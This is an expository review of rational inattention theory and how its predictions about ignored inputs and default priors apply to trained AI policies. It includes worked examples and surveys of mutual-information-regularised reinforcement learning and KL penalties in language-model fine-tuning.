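# Rational inattention and trained AI policies: which inputs they ignore and which priors they rely on

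## The theory: what it predicts about ignored inputs and priors

Rational inattention is an economic theory about decision-makers who use only some of the information available to them. For example, a shopper doesn't compare the price of every item in every nearby shop, and a saver doesn't revise the household budget after each piece of financial news. The theory treats this neglect as sensible because using information takes effort. A decision-maker takes in only the information that improves its choices enough to justify the effort, and relies on its earlier expectations for the rest.

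The economist Christopher Sims began the theory with two papers, in 1998 and 2003, to explain why prices, spending and other economic quantities respond to news slowly and noisily. Existing explanations, such as the cost of changing a price list, matched the data only when economists built them into elaborate schemes. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) showed that a single constraint could produce much the same results: actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity. Capacity, a term from Claude Shannon's information theory, is the most information a channel can carry per unit of time.

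A similar description might fit trained AI systems. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, that gives the probability of each action for each input. A neural network that steers a robot or answers a question receives a large input and may respond to only a small part of it. Where it ignores the input, it must rely on something else, such as the action that usually worked best in training. Rational inattention makes exact predictions about which inputs a policy ignores and what it falls back on.

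Calling a trained policy rationally inattentive can involve up to three claims. The weakest is that the policy behaves as if using information had some cost (a pseudo-cost), whether or not the system uses any real resource. A stronger claim is that this cost is mutual information, the measure Sims chose. The third is that someone who knows the rewards, the prior belief and the cost of information can predict, before running the policy, which inputs it will ignore. People often treat evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for the other two, so it matters which claim each prediction supports.

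In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, "attention" means the weights the network uses to mix information from different positions in its input. This differs from attention in the economic sense, because a network can put large weights on a word and still make exactly the same choice it would have made without that word.

### Entropy, mutual information and the price of information

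The state of the world, s, is everything relevant that the input could reveal, and a is an action. The prior belief μ(s) is the probability that the agent gives to each state before it looks at the input. For a trained policy, the obvious candidate is the frequency of each state in the training data, but the theory also works with a mistaken prior, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out in *Rational Inattention*. A mistaken prior distorts both the agent's conclusions and its choice of what to look at.

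Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(S) = −Σₛ μ(s) ln μ(s)

The entropy of two equally likely states is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so this equals one bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss. The entropy falls to 0.61 nats at odds of 70 to 30, and to zero when the outcome is certain.

Mutual information is the average fall in entropy that comes from learning a second variable. If an observer saw only the agent's action, how much less uncertain about the state would the observer be? That quantity is I(A;S), and it is zero when the actions are independent of the state. It has a second form which is often easier to use. Let P(a|s) be the policy, and let P(a) = Σₛ μ(s) P(a|s) be the default action probabilities, which are how often the policy takes each action on average over all inputs. Then

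I(A;S) = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ P(a|s) ln [P(a|s) / P(a)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, uses this form to describe mutual information as an average distance from a centre. Here, mutual information is the average, across states, of how far the policy departs from its default. The default is the centre because the average KL divergence from any other fixed distribution would be larger.

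The agent's problem is now easy to state. It chooses the policy P(a|s) that maximises

Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ P(a|s) r(a,s) − λ·I(A;S)

where r(a,s) is the reward for action a in state s, and λ, the information price, is the reward that the agent gives up for each nat it uses. Sims's 2003 paper set a hard limit on information instead of a price. For a single problem the two versions give the same kind of solution, because a binding limit has an implicit price. They come apart when the problem changes. Multiply every reward by ten, and an agent that pays by the nat will use more information, while an agent at its fixed limit will carry on exactly as before.

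*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives a concrete interpretation of the entropy cost. If an agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, can ask any question, and incurs the same cost for each, the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy. This interpretation depends mostly on the freedom to ask anything, since a question about one narrow detail costs no more than a question about the general picture. Maćkowiak and his co-authors defend entropy only as a benchmark. They liken it to the Cobb–Douglas production function, a convenient formula economists often use to relate output to labour and capital.

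In a later paper, *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) limited the theory's scope by distinguishing information that is freely available but unused from information that someone has to produce. A clinical trial that settles a question with even odds about a drug yields one bit, and so does stepping outside to see whether it is raining, but the trial costs far more. The theory therefore suits a network that already has its whole input better than it suits an agent that must run a search or an experiment to get the facts.

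### The logit rule

An agent that gathers information ordinarily receives a signal, forms a belief and then acts. The problem above leaves out the signal, and Matějka and McKay show why this loses nothing. Suppose two different signals both lead the agent to take action a. If they are merged into one signal that reveals only that one of the two occurred, the agent still takes a and gets the same reward, but with a smaller penalty for information. An optimal agent therefore has at most one signal per action, and that signal may as well be the recommendation "take a". So researchers studying trained systems can state the theory's predictions using only inputs and action probabilities, without finding the signal inside the network.

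The solution follows from one comparison. Within a state s, shift a little probability towards action a. Per unit of probability shifted, and leaving aside the common factor μ(s), the reward rises by r(a,s) and the information rises by ln [P(a|s)/P(a)]; the remaining terms of the derivative cancel. At the optimum no shift from one action to another can help, so the quantity

r(a,s) − λ ln [P(a|s) / P(a)]

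must be the same for every action that the policy uses in that state. Solve for P(a|s), and choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

P(a|s) = P(a) exp(r(a,s)/λ) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σₐ P(a) exp(r(a,s)/λ)

This is the logit rule, which Matějka and McKay proved for any finite set of actions and any prior. Sims's 2006 paper has the same first-order condition for a consumer choosing how much to save, and *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) derives a logit form for discrete choices from Sims's hypothesis.

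The rule is easier to read as odds. For two actions a and b that the policy uses,

ln [P(a|s)/P(b|s)] = ln [P(a)/P(b)] + [r(a,s) − r(b,s)]/λ

The first term on the right is a bias that is the same in every state. The second term is the evidence, and λ sets how much it counts. As λ goes to zero, the evidence outweighs the bias and the policy picks the best action in every state. As λ grows without limit, the policy picks the action that looks best based on the prior belief alone.

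The default probabilities are part of the solution, so the rule needs a second condition to pin them down. Averaged over states, the policy has to give back its own defaults. Dividing that requirement by P(a) gives, for every action in use,

Σₛ μ(s) exp(r(a,s)/λ) / Z(s) = 1

This condition separates rational inattention from an ordinary logit model. An agent that sees every reward with a random error drawn from an extreme-value distribution also chooses by a logit formula. A network's last layer usually turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, so exponentials in the output are not evidence of rational inattention. Under the theory, each action's score must equal its reward divided by λ, plus a bias, and the biases must shift in a prescribed way when the prior, the rewards or the set of actions changes.

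Matějka and McKay also give two checks that don't require knowing the size of the rewards. First, if two actions each pay the same in one state as in another, the odds between them must be the same in both states, even if the payoffs of other actions change. Second, whenever two actions pay the same as each other, the odds between them must equal the ratio of their defaults.

### A worked example with two states

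For example, a policy might label machine parts as sound or faulty, earning 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, with λ = 0.5. The reward then multiplies the odds of the right label by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39.

Let 70% of the parts be sound. The two conditions above, or the closed formula that Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, derive for problems of this type, give a default of 0.763 for the label "sound":

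P(sound) = (0.7 × 8.39 − 1) / 6.39 ≈ 0.763

The logit rule then implies that the policy classifies a sound part correctly with probability 0.763 × 7.39 / (0.763 × 7.39 + 0.237), or 0.96, and a faulty part correctly with probability 0.70. It therefore misses the common state about 4% of the time and the rare state about 30%.

An agent that lets through three in ten faulty parts can still be rational, because its net reward is higher than it would be with perfect inspection or none. This optimal policy uses 0.25 nats, is right 88% of the time and has a net reward of 0.758. An agent that reads every part perfectly earns 1, minus a penalty of 0.305 for using 0.61 nats, which leaves 0.695. An agent that never looks and calls every part sound earns 0.70.

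The KL form shows how much information the policy uses on each kind of part. The policy diverges from its default by only 0.15 nats on a sound part and by 0.47 nats on a faulty one. The divergence is larger on a faulty part because the policy seldom outputs "faulty".

The same calculation at other priors gives this table, still with λ = 0.5:

| Share of sound parts | Default for "sound" | Sound parts missed | Faulty parts missed | Information used (nats) |
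|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 12% | 12% | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 4% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.6% | 76% | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The miss rates change a great deal down the table, but the beliefs behind the labels do not. At a prior of 0.5, a part labelled sound is sound with probability 0.88, and a part labelled faulty is faulty with the same probability. At a prior of 0.7, the first figure is 0.7 × 0.96 / 0.763 and the second is 0.3 × 0.70 / 0.237, both again 0.88. The general reason, according to Csaba, is that under a mutual-information cost, the probability of a state after action a, divided by its probability after action b, equals exp([r(a,s) − r(b,s)]/λ), which does not depend on the prior. Here the ratio is 7.39, or about 0.88/0.12. Maćkowiak and his co-authors add that the beliefs themselves often stay the same when the prior changes slightly, provided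 there are no more states than actions.

Whether beliefs stay fixed as the prior changes is a sharper test than the miss rates. Under a rival explanation, the policy has a fixed sensor that errs 12% of the time on either kind of part. At a prior of 0.5, this policy is indistinguishable from the rationally inattentive one. At 0.7, a policy that follows the sensor still misses 12% of each kind, but a part labelled sound is now sound with probability 0.95, and one labelled faulty is faulty with probability only 0.76. Under rational inattention, these probabilities would stay the same as at 0.5 and the error rates would change.

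The last row of the table follows from the same fact. Beliefs after the two labels must average to the prior, weighted by how often each label occurs. If the policy uses both labels, its belief that a part is sound must be 0.88 after one and 0.12 after the other, and no weighted average of those two numbers equals 0.9. Once the prior reaches about 0.88, the policy ignores the input completely and calls every part sound.

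This threshold, exp(1/λ) / (1 + exp(1/λ)), changes with λ. With the prior still at 0.7, the policy misses only 4% of faulty parts if λ is halved to 0.25, but 84% if λ is raised to 1. Above a λ of about 1.18, it ignores the input entirely. Raising the reward r for a correct label has the same effect as lowering λ, because the rule depends only on the ratio r/λ. For example, a reward of 2 at λ = 0.5 gives the same behaviour as a reward of 1 at λ = 0.25.

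### Several inputs at once

A real policy receives many inputs, and the theory predicts which ones the policy will ignore. This prediction is clearest when the inputs are normally distributed (Gaussian) and the losses are quadratic.

Suppose a controller has to set several outputs, each of which should match its own input. The inputs xᵢ are independent and Gaussian with variance σᵢ², and a mismatch costs wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², where wᵢ is the weight of that output. With this loss the best signal is the input plus Gaussian noise. Let ξ be the share of an input's variance that the controller resolves, so that ξ = 0 means it ignores the input and ξ = 1 means it knows the value exactly. Write v for the weight times the variance, wᵢσᵢ². For each input the controller then minimises

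v(1 − ξ) + (λ/2) ln [1/(1 − ξ)]

The first term is the loss that remains and the second is the price of the information. A little more attention saves v per unit of ξ and costs λ/(2(1 − ξ)). At ξ = 0 that cost is λ/2. So if v is at most λ/2, even the first scrap of information is not worth having, and the controller ignores the input. Otherwise it reads until the two sides balance, at

ξ = 1 − λ/(2v)

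Maćkowiak and his co-authors derive this threshold for a manager who sets prices.

For example, three inputs might have weighted variances of 4, 1 and 0.2, with λ = 1 and therefore a threshold of 0.5. The controller resolves 87.5% of the variance of the largest input and 50% of the middle one, and ignores the smallest. It uses 1.5 bits on the first, 0.5 on the second and none on the third. The remaining loss is 0.5 on each of the two inputs it reads and the full 0.2 on the third. The outputs are also damped. On average, the first moves by 0.875 for each unit of change in its input, and the second by 0.5. Doubling all the stakes would raise the third weighted variance to 0.4, still under the threshold. Tripling them would raise it to 0.6, and the controller would then read the third input, with ξ of about 0.17.

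The threshold applies to each input separately when each input has its own output, or when some restriction forces the agent to read the inputs separately. If a single output must instead match a weighted sum of all three inputs, and signals are unrestricted, the agent wants to know only the sum. Maćkowiak and his co-authors show that its best signal is then the sum plus noise. In the example, the sum has a weighted variance of 5.2, the agent resolves about 90% of it, and the output responds to all three inputs in proportion to their weights, including the smallest. A test on a trained system therefore cannot assume that the policy ignores an input just because it contributes little.

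The odds form of the logit rule implies that, in general, changing one input with the others held fixed leaves the action probabilities unchanged exactly when it leaves unchanged every difference in reward between actions the policy uses. This can happen in two ways. The input may be redundant, meaning that it has no bearing on the rewards once the other inputs are given, as with a noisy copy of a reading the policy already has. Or the input may matter only for choosing among actions of which the policy uses at most one. The third input above is an example of this second case, because the controller holds the third output at its average, so no two actions in use differ in that output.

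The logit rule covers only states that have positive probability under the prior. So if two inputs are redundant because they always agreed in training, the theory does not predict what the policy does when an experimenter makes them disagree.

### Actions that a policy never takes

Which inputs a policy ignores thus depends on which actions it uses, and often it uses few. Caplin and his co-authors supplied the missing condition. Matějka and McKay's equation has to hold for every action in use, but many policies satisfy it without being optimal. A policy that always takes the same action does so trivially. The full condition adds that for every action *not* in use,

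Σₛ μ(s) exp(r(a,s)/λ) / Z(s) ≤ 1

Together with the logit rule, the two parts are necessary and sufficient for an optimum.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard procedure for solving the problem, shows what the sum means. It starts from a guess at the default probabilities, computes the logit rule, averages it over states to get new defaults, and repeats. Each round multiplies an action's default probability by this sum, so the action gains probability if the sum is above 1 and loses it if the sum is below 1. At the end, every action has either a sum of 1 or a default probability of zero. Because the logit rule weights each action by its default probability, an action with a default of zero has probability zero in every state, including those where it would have been the best choice.

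Caplin and colleagues give an example with ten options, exactly one of which is good. The good one pays 1 and the others pay 0. The first option has a 22% prior probability of being the good one, and this probability falls by a fifth with each later option. At λ = 1 the agent uses only the first three options, and the paper's formula puts the defaults at about 54%, 32% and 14%. The good option is among the other seven 45% of the time, but the agent never picks any of them and learns nothing about them. Whichever of the first three the agent picks has about a 31% chance of being the good one, even though their prior chances were 22%, 18% and 14%. The fourth option's prior of 11.5% is just too low for the agent to use it.

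Agents may leave many actions unused even when they can choose from a continuous range. In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, Jung, Kim and colleagues found that agents under a Shannon limit tend to repeat a discrete set of actions. A policy that could turn a wheel to any angle but uses only a handful of angles would fit the theory, though many other causes could produce the same behavior.

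The set of actions an agent uses can change in ways that are hard to guess as λ falls. In another of Caplin's examples, one option yields 5.5 for certain and each of five risky options yields 10 or 0 with equal chance. At λ = 30, the agent takes the safe option without gathering any information. At λ = 20, it uses all six options. At λ = 2, it drops the safe option, and at λ = 1, it uses it again. When λ is high, the agent chooses the safe option because learning about the others isn't worthwhile. When λ is low, it falls back on the safe option in the rare cases where all five risky options yield 0. At values in between, such as λ = 2, identifying those rare cases isn't worth the information it requires.

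So a lower price of information does not bring every action back in an orderly sequence. But total information use never falls when the price falls. If the agent switched to a policy that used less information at the lower price, that policy would also have been better at the higher price, and the agent would already have chosen it.

Adding an action can also make an agent attend to an input it had ignored. Matějka and McKay consider an agent that can take a safe or a risky action and is confident enough in the safe one to ignore the state. They then add a third action that has a large reward in one state and a large loss in the other. This makes it worthwhile to learn the state, and with that information the agent also begins to take the risky action, which it had never used. In models where an agent only adds random noise to each reward, a new action can never make an existing one more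 likely to be chosen. An experimenter who finds that a policy ignores an input has therefore shown this only for the actions and rewards tested, and the theory does not justify extending the finding to others.

### Five predictions

The theory does not require an agent to solve equations. Maćkowiak and his co-authors describe it as an "as-if" model that fits best where an agent faces a decision many times with plenty of information available, and so can learn a good strategy from experience. Training a network on many examples looks like such a setting because it supplies the repetition, but it does not by itself impose a penalty for using information. Experiments are needed to show whether trained policies behave as if there were one. The theory makes five predictions that can be tested.

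1. **A policy ignores inputs that are redundant or of low value.** Redundant inputs drop out at any positive price. Inputs of low value drop out when the actions in use no longer differ in any way that depends on them; in the Gaussian case with separate outputs, this happens when weight times variance is at most λ/2. Many costs other than mutual information would also lead a policy to neglect unimportant inputs, so only the exact threshold bears on which cost is at work.

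2. **Choices follow the logit rule around the default action probabilities.** The log-odds between two actions should rise in a straight line with the difference in their rewards, with slope 1/λ, and should equal the log-odds of the defaults where the rewards are equal. This form belongs to the mutual-information cost in particular. Csaba's alternative costs also tilt choices away from a default, but along a different curve.

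3. **Higher stakes or a lower λ bring inputs back into use.** Nearly every theory of costly information agrees on the direction. The amount is specific, since doubling all rewards must have the same effect as halving λ. Comparing choices across several levels of reward also allows broader tests, such as the two conditions in Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, which check whether any information cost at all could explain the data.

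4. **A policy misses rare states more often than common ones.** With equal rewards for each correct answer, the errors should pile up on the rare state and become total once the prior passes a threshold. A policy that reads a graded signal of fixed quality and applies Bayes' rule will also favour the common state. The distinguishing mark of rational inattention is that the beliefs after each action stay the same while the prior moves.

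5. **The form of an input, and how hard it is to read, make no difference.** Economists call this invariance. Split one state into two that pay the same, or write a number in words instead of digits, and the policy should behave as before, because mutual information counts only what an input reveals about the state. Caplin and his co-authors note that the splitting property is what picks out mutual information from a wider class of costs. It is also where the theory is most exposed, since people in perceptual experiments already violate it.

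## Agents trained to pay for information

The theory should be easiest to test in an agent trained with an explicit information cost. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, and several groups of researchers have subtracted the mutual-information cost from those rewards. This makes two of the theory's claims true by construction: that a cost exists, and that it is mutual information. Training might still not produce the policy that the theory predicts, because learning algorithms only approximate the optimum, and because these agents make long sequences of decisions while the logit rule covers a single one.

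Many of these agents began as models of people. Cognitive scientists call it policy compression when a person with limited capacity gives up some reward for a simpler policy. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found that people lean towards the actions they take most often overall, and so discard some information about their current situation. They did this more when the same action was best in several situations, and more still when they had more to remember. As λ rises, the logit rule behaves in roughly the same way.

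### MI-SARSA step by step

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) presents MI-SARSA, a recent algorithm from this line of work, as a model of human learning. (Sims here is the cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims, not the economist Christopher Sims.) MI-SARSA modifies SARSA, an older algorithm named for the data it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. SARSA keeps a table of values Q(s,a), each estimating the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. MI-SARSA adds a much smaller table, p(a), a running estimate of the default action probabilities, which start out equal. Each step then goes as follows.

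1. The agent takes action a in state s, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It shrinks every default probability by a small fraction η and adds η to the action it just took. Over time, p(a) comes to track how often the agent takes each action, whatever the state.
3. It subtracts the price of information from the reward: r̂ = r − β[log π(a|s) − log p(a)].
4. It picks the next action a′ with probability proportional to exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ), where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is.
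5. It moves the old value towards the new evidence: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r̂ + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]. Here α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The β in step 3 is the information price λ. Suppose there are four actions, each with a default probability of 0.25, and in some state the agent moves up with probability 0.9. The penalty for moving up is β × ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.28β. Each of the other three actions has a probability of about 0.033 in that state, so taking one earns a bonus of about 2.0β. Weighted by the actions' probabilities, the average penalty is 0.95β. This average is β times the KL divergence between the policy in that state and the default. Averaged over the states the agent visits, the penalty is β times the mutual information.

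Step 4 departs from the theory in a way that is easy to miss. The logit rule multiplies each exponential by the action's default probability, but MI-SARSA chooses using Q alone, and the default enters only through the penalty inside Q. How much does this matter? Write R(s,a) for the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, before the current step's penalty. Once the values stop changing, Q(s,a) = R(s,a) − β ln[π(a|s)/p(a)], and putting this into step 4 gives

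π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(β/(β+τ)) · exp(R(s,a)/(β+τ))

The logit rule would be p(a) · exp(R(s,a)/β). The two agree only if τ is small compared with β. If τ equals β, and two equally good actions have defaults of 80% and 20%, the agent will choose between them at odds of 2 to 1 instead of the 4 to 1 that the logit rule predicts. The slope of the log-odds will also be half the predicted value. An experimenter who ran the exact test of the logit rule on this agent without allowing for the temperature would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent isn't penalized for mutual information.

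### Where the agent still uses its location

Wu and Sims trained MI-SARSA in two grid worlds. Frozen Lake is an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a hole and −1 for each step. Cliff Walking is a 4 × 12 grid with a cliff along one side, where the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for stepping into the cliff. In both worlds, the state is the agent's square and the agent can move in four directions. They trained agents at values of β from 0 to 5, with 50 random seeds, for 1,000 episodes each, then measured each agent's return and use of information over another 100 episodes.

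In both worlds, policies that used more information received more reward. At β = 0, the policy diverged from its default by large amounts that varied across the grid. At higher β, the divergence fell close to its minimum on much of the grid, which means that the agent's location there made little difference to its move. The divergence stayed high near the goal and the holes in Frozen Lake, and along the narrow safe path above the cliff in Cliff Walking, where a wrong step loses a lot of reward.

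This agrees with the first prediction, that a policy ignores inputs of low value. The agreement is only qualitative because Wu and Sims do not compare the learned policies with a computed optimum, though computing one should be feasible on grids this small. They also use the divergence in each state to predict reaction times, assuming that a choice takes longer the further it is from the default, but they have not yet compared those predictions with human data.

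In a second experiment, each agent trained on 20 versions of a grid in turn, with 100 episodes in each. The Frozen Lake versions had different holes, and the Cliff Walking versions had three monsters in different places. Wu and Sims compared the average return over the first 20 episodes of each new version with the average over the last 20 episodes of the previous one. When β was low, returns dropped sharply at each change. As β rose, the drop shrank towards zero, but the return that agents eventually reached in each version also fell steadily.

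Both effects arise because a compressed policy consists largely of habits that it applies on most squares, such as heading roughly towards the goal, and these remain about as useful when the holes move. An agent that has fitted its moves to each square earns more while the grid stays the same, but has more to unlearn when it changes. Part of the compressed agents' smaller drop, however, occurs simply because an agent that was earning little has little to lose. At the highest prices, earnings even rose after the grid changed, which Wu and Sims attribute to slow learning, since those agents were still improving when each version ended. A smaller drop is therefore not evidence that compressed agents earn more after a change.

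### What sequential decisions add

In the one-shot theory, the states have fixed probabilities and each action has a fixed reward. Neither holds for an agent that acts repeatedly, because its actions determine which states it visits and the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, point out both departures from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory behind the one-shot results. They also note that researchers disagree about which state probabilities to use. Some fix them in advance, and others use the frequencies with which the policy visits each state. Predicting a policy's defaults requires knowing which choice its designers made.

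In *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, Fox and Tishby (2015) worked out much of the sequential theory for agents that act only on their latest observation. They recovered the logit rule, with the immediate reward replaced by that reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. That value includes the penalty for information the agent will need later. Unlike in the one-shot theory, an agent can therefore reduce this penalty by avoiding situations that demand close attention, for example by taking a longer route well away from a cliff.

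Their simplest example also shows why an optimum is harder to recognise. The world has two states, which the agent can't see, and the agent has two actions, one for putting the world into each state. It receives a reward whenever the state changes. Choosing an action by coin toss at each step earns half of the available reward on average. Strict alternation earns all of it, but the agent needs one bit of information per step to know whether the step is odd or even, and Fox and Tishby penalise reading a clock just as they penalise using any other input.

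Once the price falls below 1 per nat, some alternation becomes worthwhile and coin-tossing is no longer optimal. The coin-tossing policy still passes the tests that identify an optimum in the one-shot theory, because as long as the agent expects to toss a coin at the next step, both actions are equally good now and it has no reason to look at the clock. In Fox and Tishby's algorithm, however, the slightest lean towards alternating grows until the agent alternates. More generally, they can guarantee only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve.

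The second example is a robot that carries items from the left end of a corridor to the right. Its actions fail 20% of the time, its location sensor is right 88% of the time and its load sensor only 70%. When information is expensive, the robot acts more randomly, and the information it does use comes from the sensors. As the price falls, its actions become regular enough that the clock is a better guide than the load sensor to whether it is loaded, and the robot switches to the clock. At very low prices, it follows the clock over both sensors and unloads on schedule even if they indicate that it is in the wrong place or carrying nothing.

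This complicates the third prediction, that a lower price brings inputs back into use. As the price falls, the robot uses more information in total, but it stops relying on inputs it used when information was expensive, because its own behaviour has become predictable enough to make them nearly redundant. In the one-shot theory, by contrast, whether an input is redundant depends only on the world.

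In some sequential problems, any local optimum is also a global one. *Rationally Inattentive Control of Markov Processes* (Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn, 2015) studies the economist Sims's version, which has a hard limit on information, for a controller that chooses what to observe and minimizes its long-run average cost. The paper shows that choosing a signal and a response to it reduces to choosing a policy directly, much as Matějka and McKay showed for one decision. The resulting problem is convex, so any local optimum is global.

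An algorithm can stop short of the solution even when the problem is well behaved. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent choosing among three slot-machine arms, with uncertain beliefs about their payoffs centred on −1, 0 and 1. The agent incurred a penalty for each unit of information passing from these beliefs to its choice. When the penalty was low, the agent pulled each arm about as often as that arm was likely to be the best. At moderate penalties, it settled on the arm with the highest expected payoff. Above a penalty of about 10, it drifted towards pulling all three equally often.

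The drift toward random choice can't be optimal, because always pulling the best-looking arm also uses no information and earns more. The cause is probably the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which here starts from equal defaults and runs for a fixed number of rounds. When the price of information is high, each round hardly changes the defaults, so they stay nearly equal. The agent didn't fall back on the action the theory specifies, even though its objective contained the right penalty.

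### The penalty in deep reinforcement learning

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) applied the same penalty to neural-network agents seven years before MI-SARSA. Its agent follows the logit rule more closely than MI-SARSA does, because it weights each action by its learned default as well as its value. The agent also uses these defaults when it explores, so it tries common actions more often than rare ones.

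They tested it on 19 Atari games against DQN, a standard deep-learning agent with no penalty, and soft Q-learning, which rewards random behaviour and so in effect holds all defaults equal. After 50 million steps, the median score of the mutual-information agent, scaled to human performance, was about 30% higher than that of soft Q-learning and 50% higher than that of DQN. Its best version outscored the best versions of the other two in 11 of the 19 games.

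These scores are weak evidence of which inputs a trained agent ignores, because the weight on the information penalty changed during training. In the version for small grids, Grau-Moya and colleagues lowered the weight during training until the penalty vanished, so that it would not constrain the final policy. In the Atari version, they tied the weight to the error in the value estimates, so it fell as those estimates improved. The penalty served as a training aid, and the results show that a learned default helps an agent learn faster.

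They also describe how the method could fail. If an action is essential once but harmful nearly everywhere else, its default probability may fall so low that the agent never tries it in the one place where it matters. In the theory, an agent with an optimal policy knows an action's rewards and omits it because using it isn't worth the information required. A learning agent may omit the same action without ever learning its rewards, and its behaviour would look identical.

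The shared default also complicates the mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve the policy in one state without changing it in the others. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, explain that this no longer works because the default averages over all states, so a change in one state alters the penalty in every other. They proved that alternating between updating the policy and updating the default converges to the optimum when the value of future states is held fixed, but they have no such proof for the whole learning process. On simulated robots, their agent beat soft actor-critic, a leading method whose default treats all actions equally, in the simpler tasks and in one of the harder ones. The penalty didn't always help, and they suggest this is because it keeps a policy close to its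 past actions, which may not be the best ones.

### A manager with a price for each input

MI-SARSA can estimate its defaults by counting. Counting is harder when actions and observations are numerous or continuous, and Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) used a different estimator in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*. They trained a manager (the "principal") to set wages for simulated employees, with a penalty on the information it used. A second network, the discriminator, receives pairs of observations and actions. Some pairs are real, and others match an observation with an action from a different moment. The discriminator is trained to tell them apart, which is possible only if actions depend on observations. If it is well trained on equal numbers of each, the log-odds it gives to a pair being real equal the pair's contribution to the mutual information.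 That amount, multiplied by a penalty weight, is subtracted from the manager's reward.

In their first experiment, the manager chose a wage for each level of output from one employee. As the penalty on mutual information rose, wages depended less on output and profits fell. Mu and colleagues then replaced this penalty with a bonus for randomness (entropy), which many reinforcement-learning algorithms include. A manager needs no information to pay zero wages every time, so an optimal manager's profit should never fall below what that policy earns. Profits fell towards this floor as the mutual-information penalty rose, but they quickly dropped below it under the entropy bonus. The bonus rewards randomness itself, whereas the theory doesn't penalize a policy that is the same in every state. This is one of the few experiments in this report that distinguish a mutual-information penalty from an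 alternative.

In a longer experiment, the manager had four employees whose ability it couldn't see. It could observe hours worked and total output without penalty. Mu and colleagues added a learned amount of noise to the manager's observations of each employee's output and effort, and penalized it for the information that remained, at one rate for output and another for effort.

The manager paid most attention to individual output at the start of an episode, and this early attention was greater in longer episodes. Ability did not change, so the manager could keep using what it learned early. Raising the penalty for observing output also tended to reduce the manager's attention to effort, because effort reveals little about ability when output is uncertain. Each input was therefore more useful when the manager also observed the other, unlike in the Gaussian example, where each input has its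 own threshold.

Raising the manager's cost of observing *effort* increased profits. Employees could now appear more able by working harder, but because they all did so, the manager got the extra output with hardly any change in wages. A higher cost of information can never benefit a lone decision-maker, but it benefited this manager because the employees changed their behavior in response to what the manager ignored.

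Setting a separate price for each input also gives up invariance, because the same fact can now cost more through one input than through another. Invariance helped make the theory testable. An observer who sees the manager ignore effort can no longer tell whether observing effort had little value or a high price, and if the prices can be chosen freely, the theory can fit almost any pattern of neglect.

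### Why the KL penalty on language models is different

Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage. The KL penalty looks much like the mutual-information penalty, and both lead to a logit formula. In the table, s is a state, a is an action, x is a prompt, and y is the model's response. E stands for an average, κ is the weight on the KL penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

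| | Mutual-information penalty | KL penalty in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | E[r(a,s)] − λ·E[ln π(a∣s) − ln p(a)] | E[r(y,x)] − κ·E[ln π(y∣x) − ln π_ref(y∣x)] |
| Best policy | p(a) exp(r(a,s)/λ) / Z(s) | π_ref(y∣x) exp(r(y,x)/κ) / Z(x) |
| Reference | The policy's own average over all states | A fixed model that also sees the prompt |
| Behaviour with no penalty | The same action probabilities in every state | The same response probabilities as the reference model for each prompt |

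The two penalties can rank the same models in opposite orders, because the KL penalty uses a reference distribution that depends on the prompt and the mutual-information penalty uses one that doesn't. Suppose a reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time to one prompt and 10% of the time to another, and the two prompts are equally common. If fine-tuning leaves these answers unchanged, the KL penalty is zero, but the mutual information between prompt and answer is 0.37 nats. If the fine-tuned model instead ignores the prompt and answers "yes" half the time, the mutual information falls to zero, but the KL divergence from the reference model rises to 0.51 nats.

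Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, studied the cases in between by training simulated bodies and maze-running agents alongside a default policy that saw only part of the input. The default policy for a walking body might receive the positions of its joints but not the location of the goal, and so learn to walk without heading anywhere specific. With such a default, the agents learned much faster on some tasks. The paper also showed that the average KL divergence of the agent's policy from the default is at least as large as the information that the actions carry about the hidden part of the input, given the visible part. The two are equal when the default matches the agent's average behaviour for each visible input.

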